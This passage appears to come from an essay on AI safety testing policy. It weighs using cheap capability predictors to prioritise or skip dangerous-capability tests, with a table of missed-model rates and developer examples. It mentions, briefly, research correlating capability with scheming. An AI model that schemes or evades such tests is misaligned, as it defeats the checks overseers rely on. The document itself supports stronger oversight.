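Prediction can still be useful for safety. Expert testers are short of time, and even a rough prediction can help them start earlier or decide where to look first.

Developers already use predictions to bring tests forward. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies that monitor benchmark results and perplexity during training, and a few have begun to build dashboards to do so. An unexpected jump can prompt them to test the unfinished model, restrict access to it or improve their security before training ends. Under METR's template, developers also forecast how much more training compute would push their models past the limits, and share these estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. If a forecast is too low, the company prepares its safeguards sooner than necessary.

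A cheap measure that is good enough for choosing which models to give extra tests can still be too weak for choosing which models to stop testing. The table below assumes that scores on the cheap measure and results on a safety test follow a joint normal distribution, and it counts as dangerous the 5% of models with the highest safety test results. In the second column, a developer that used to test every model stops testing the half with the lowest scores on the cheap measure. In the third, a developer that can test only a quarter of its models chooses those with the highest scores on that measure.

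| Correlation between cheap score and safety test | Dangerous models missed by skipping the lower half | Dangerous models found by testing the top quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.412 | 18% | 57% |
| 0.816 | 0.4% | 94% |

The middle row uses the correlation that Apollo Research found between general capability and scheming. With the same expert time, a developer with limited testing capacity would find 57% of the dangerous models by using the score to prioritise tests, compared with 25% by choosing at random. A developer that already tested every model would go from missing none to missing almost a fifth if it used the score to skip tests. In the bottom row, the score looks safe for both prioritising and skipping tests, but that row describes models like those on record and provides little evidence about a model with a new training method or specialised data.

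Wrongly removing a test can also do more harm than wrongly adding one. If a predictor adds an unnecessary test, the developer loses money and perhaps time, but gets a result that can correct the predictor. If it removes a necessary test, the developer may release a dangerous model, and under the expected-cost rule a loss that large justifies a test even when the danger is unlikely. The Forum therefore suggests that developers may prefer to include too many models in further assessments.

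OpenAI, for example, ran more evaluations of GPT-6 Astra after judging that the model might have reached the critical level of cybersecurity capability in the company's framework. It also gathered more evidence, and in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. Had the first assessment been a false alarm, the extra evaluations would have cost money and delayed the release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has since described a process that adds checks as a model gains access to more users and systems. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

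The distinction between prioritising and skipping is less clear when the budget is fixed. If a team moves two biologists from testing a weak model to testing a strong one because a predictor recommends it, the weak model loses a test. The change may still be right, but the team should record it as a skipped test. The team could also spend some expert time on random audits of models with low predicted risk. A few audits could not show that the skipped models are free of rare dangers, but they could reveal a common mistake, such as a precursor on which capable models score zero.
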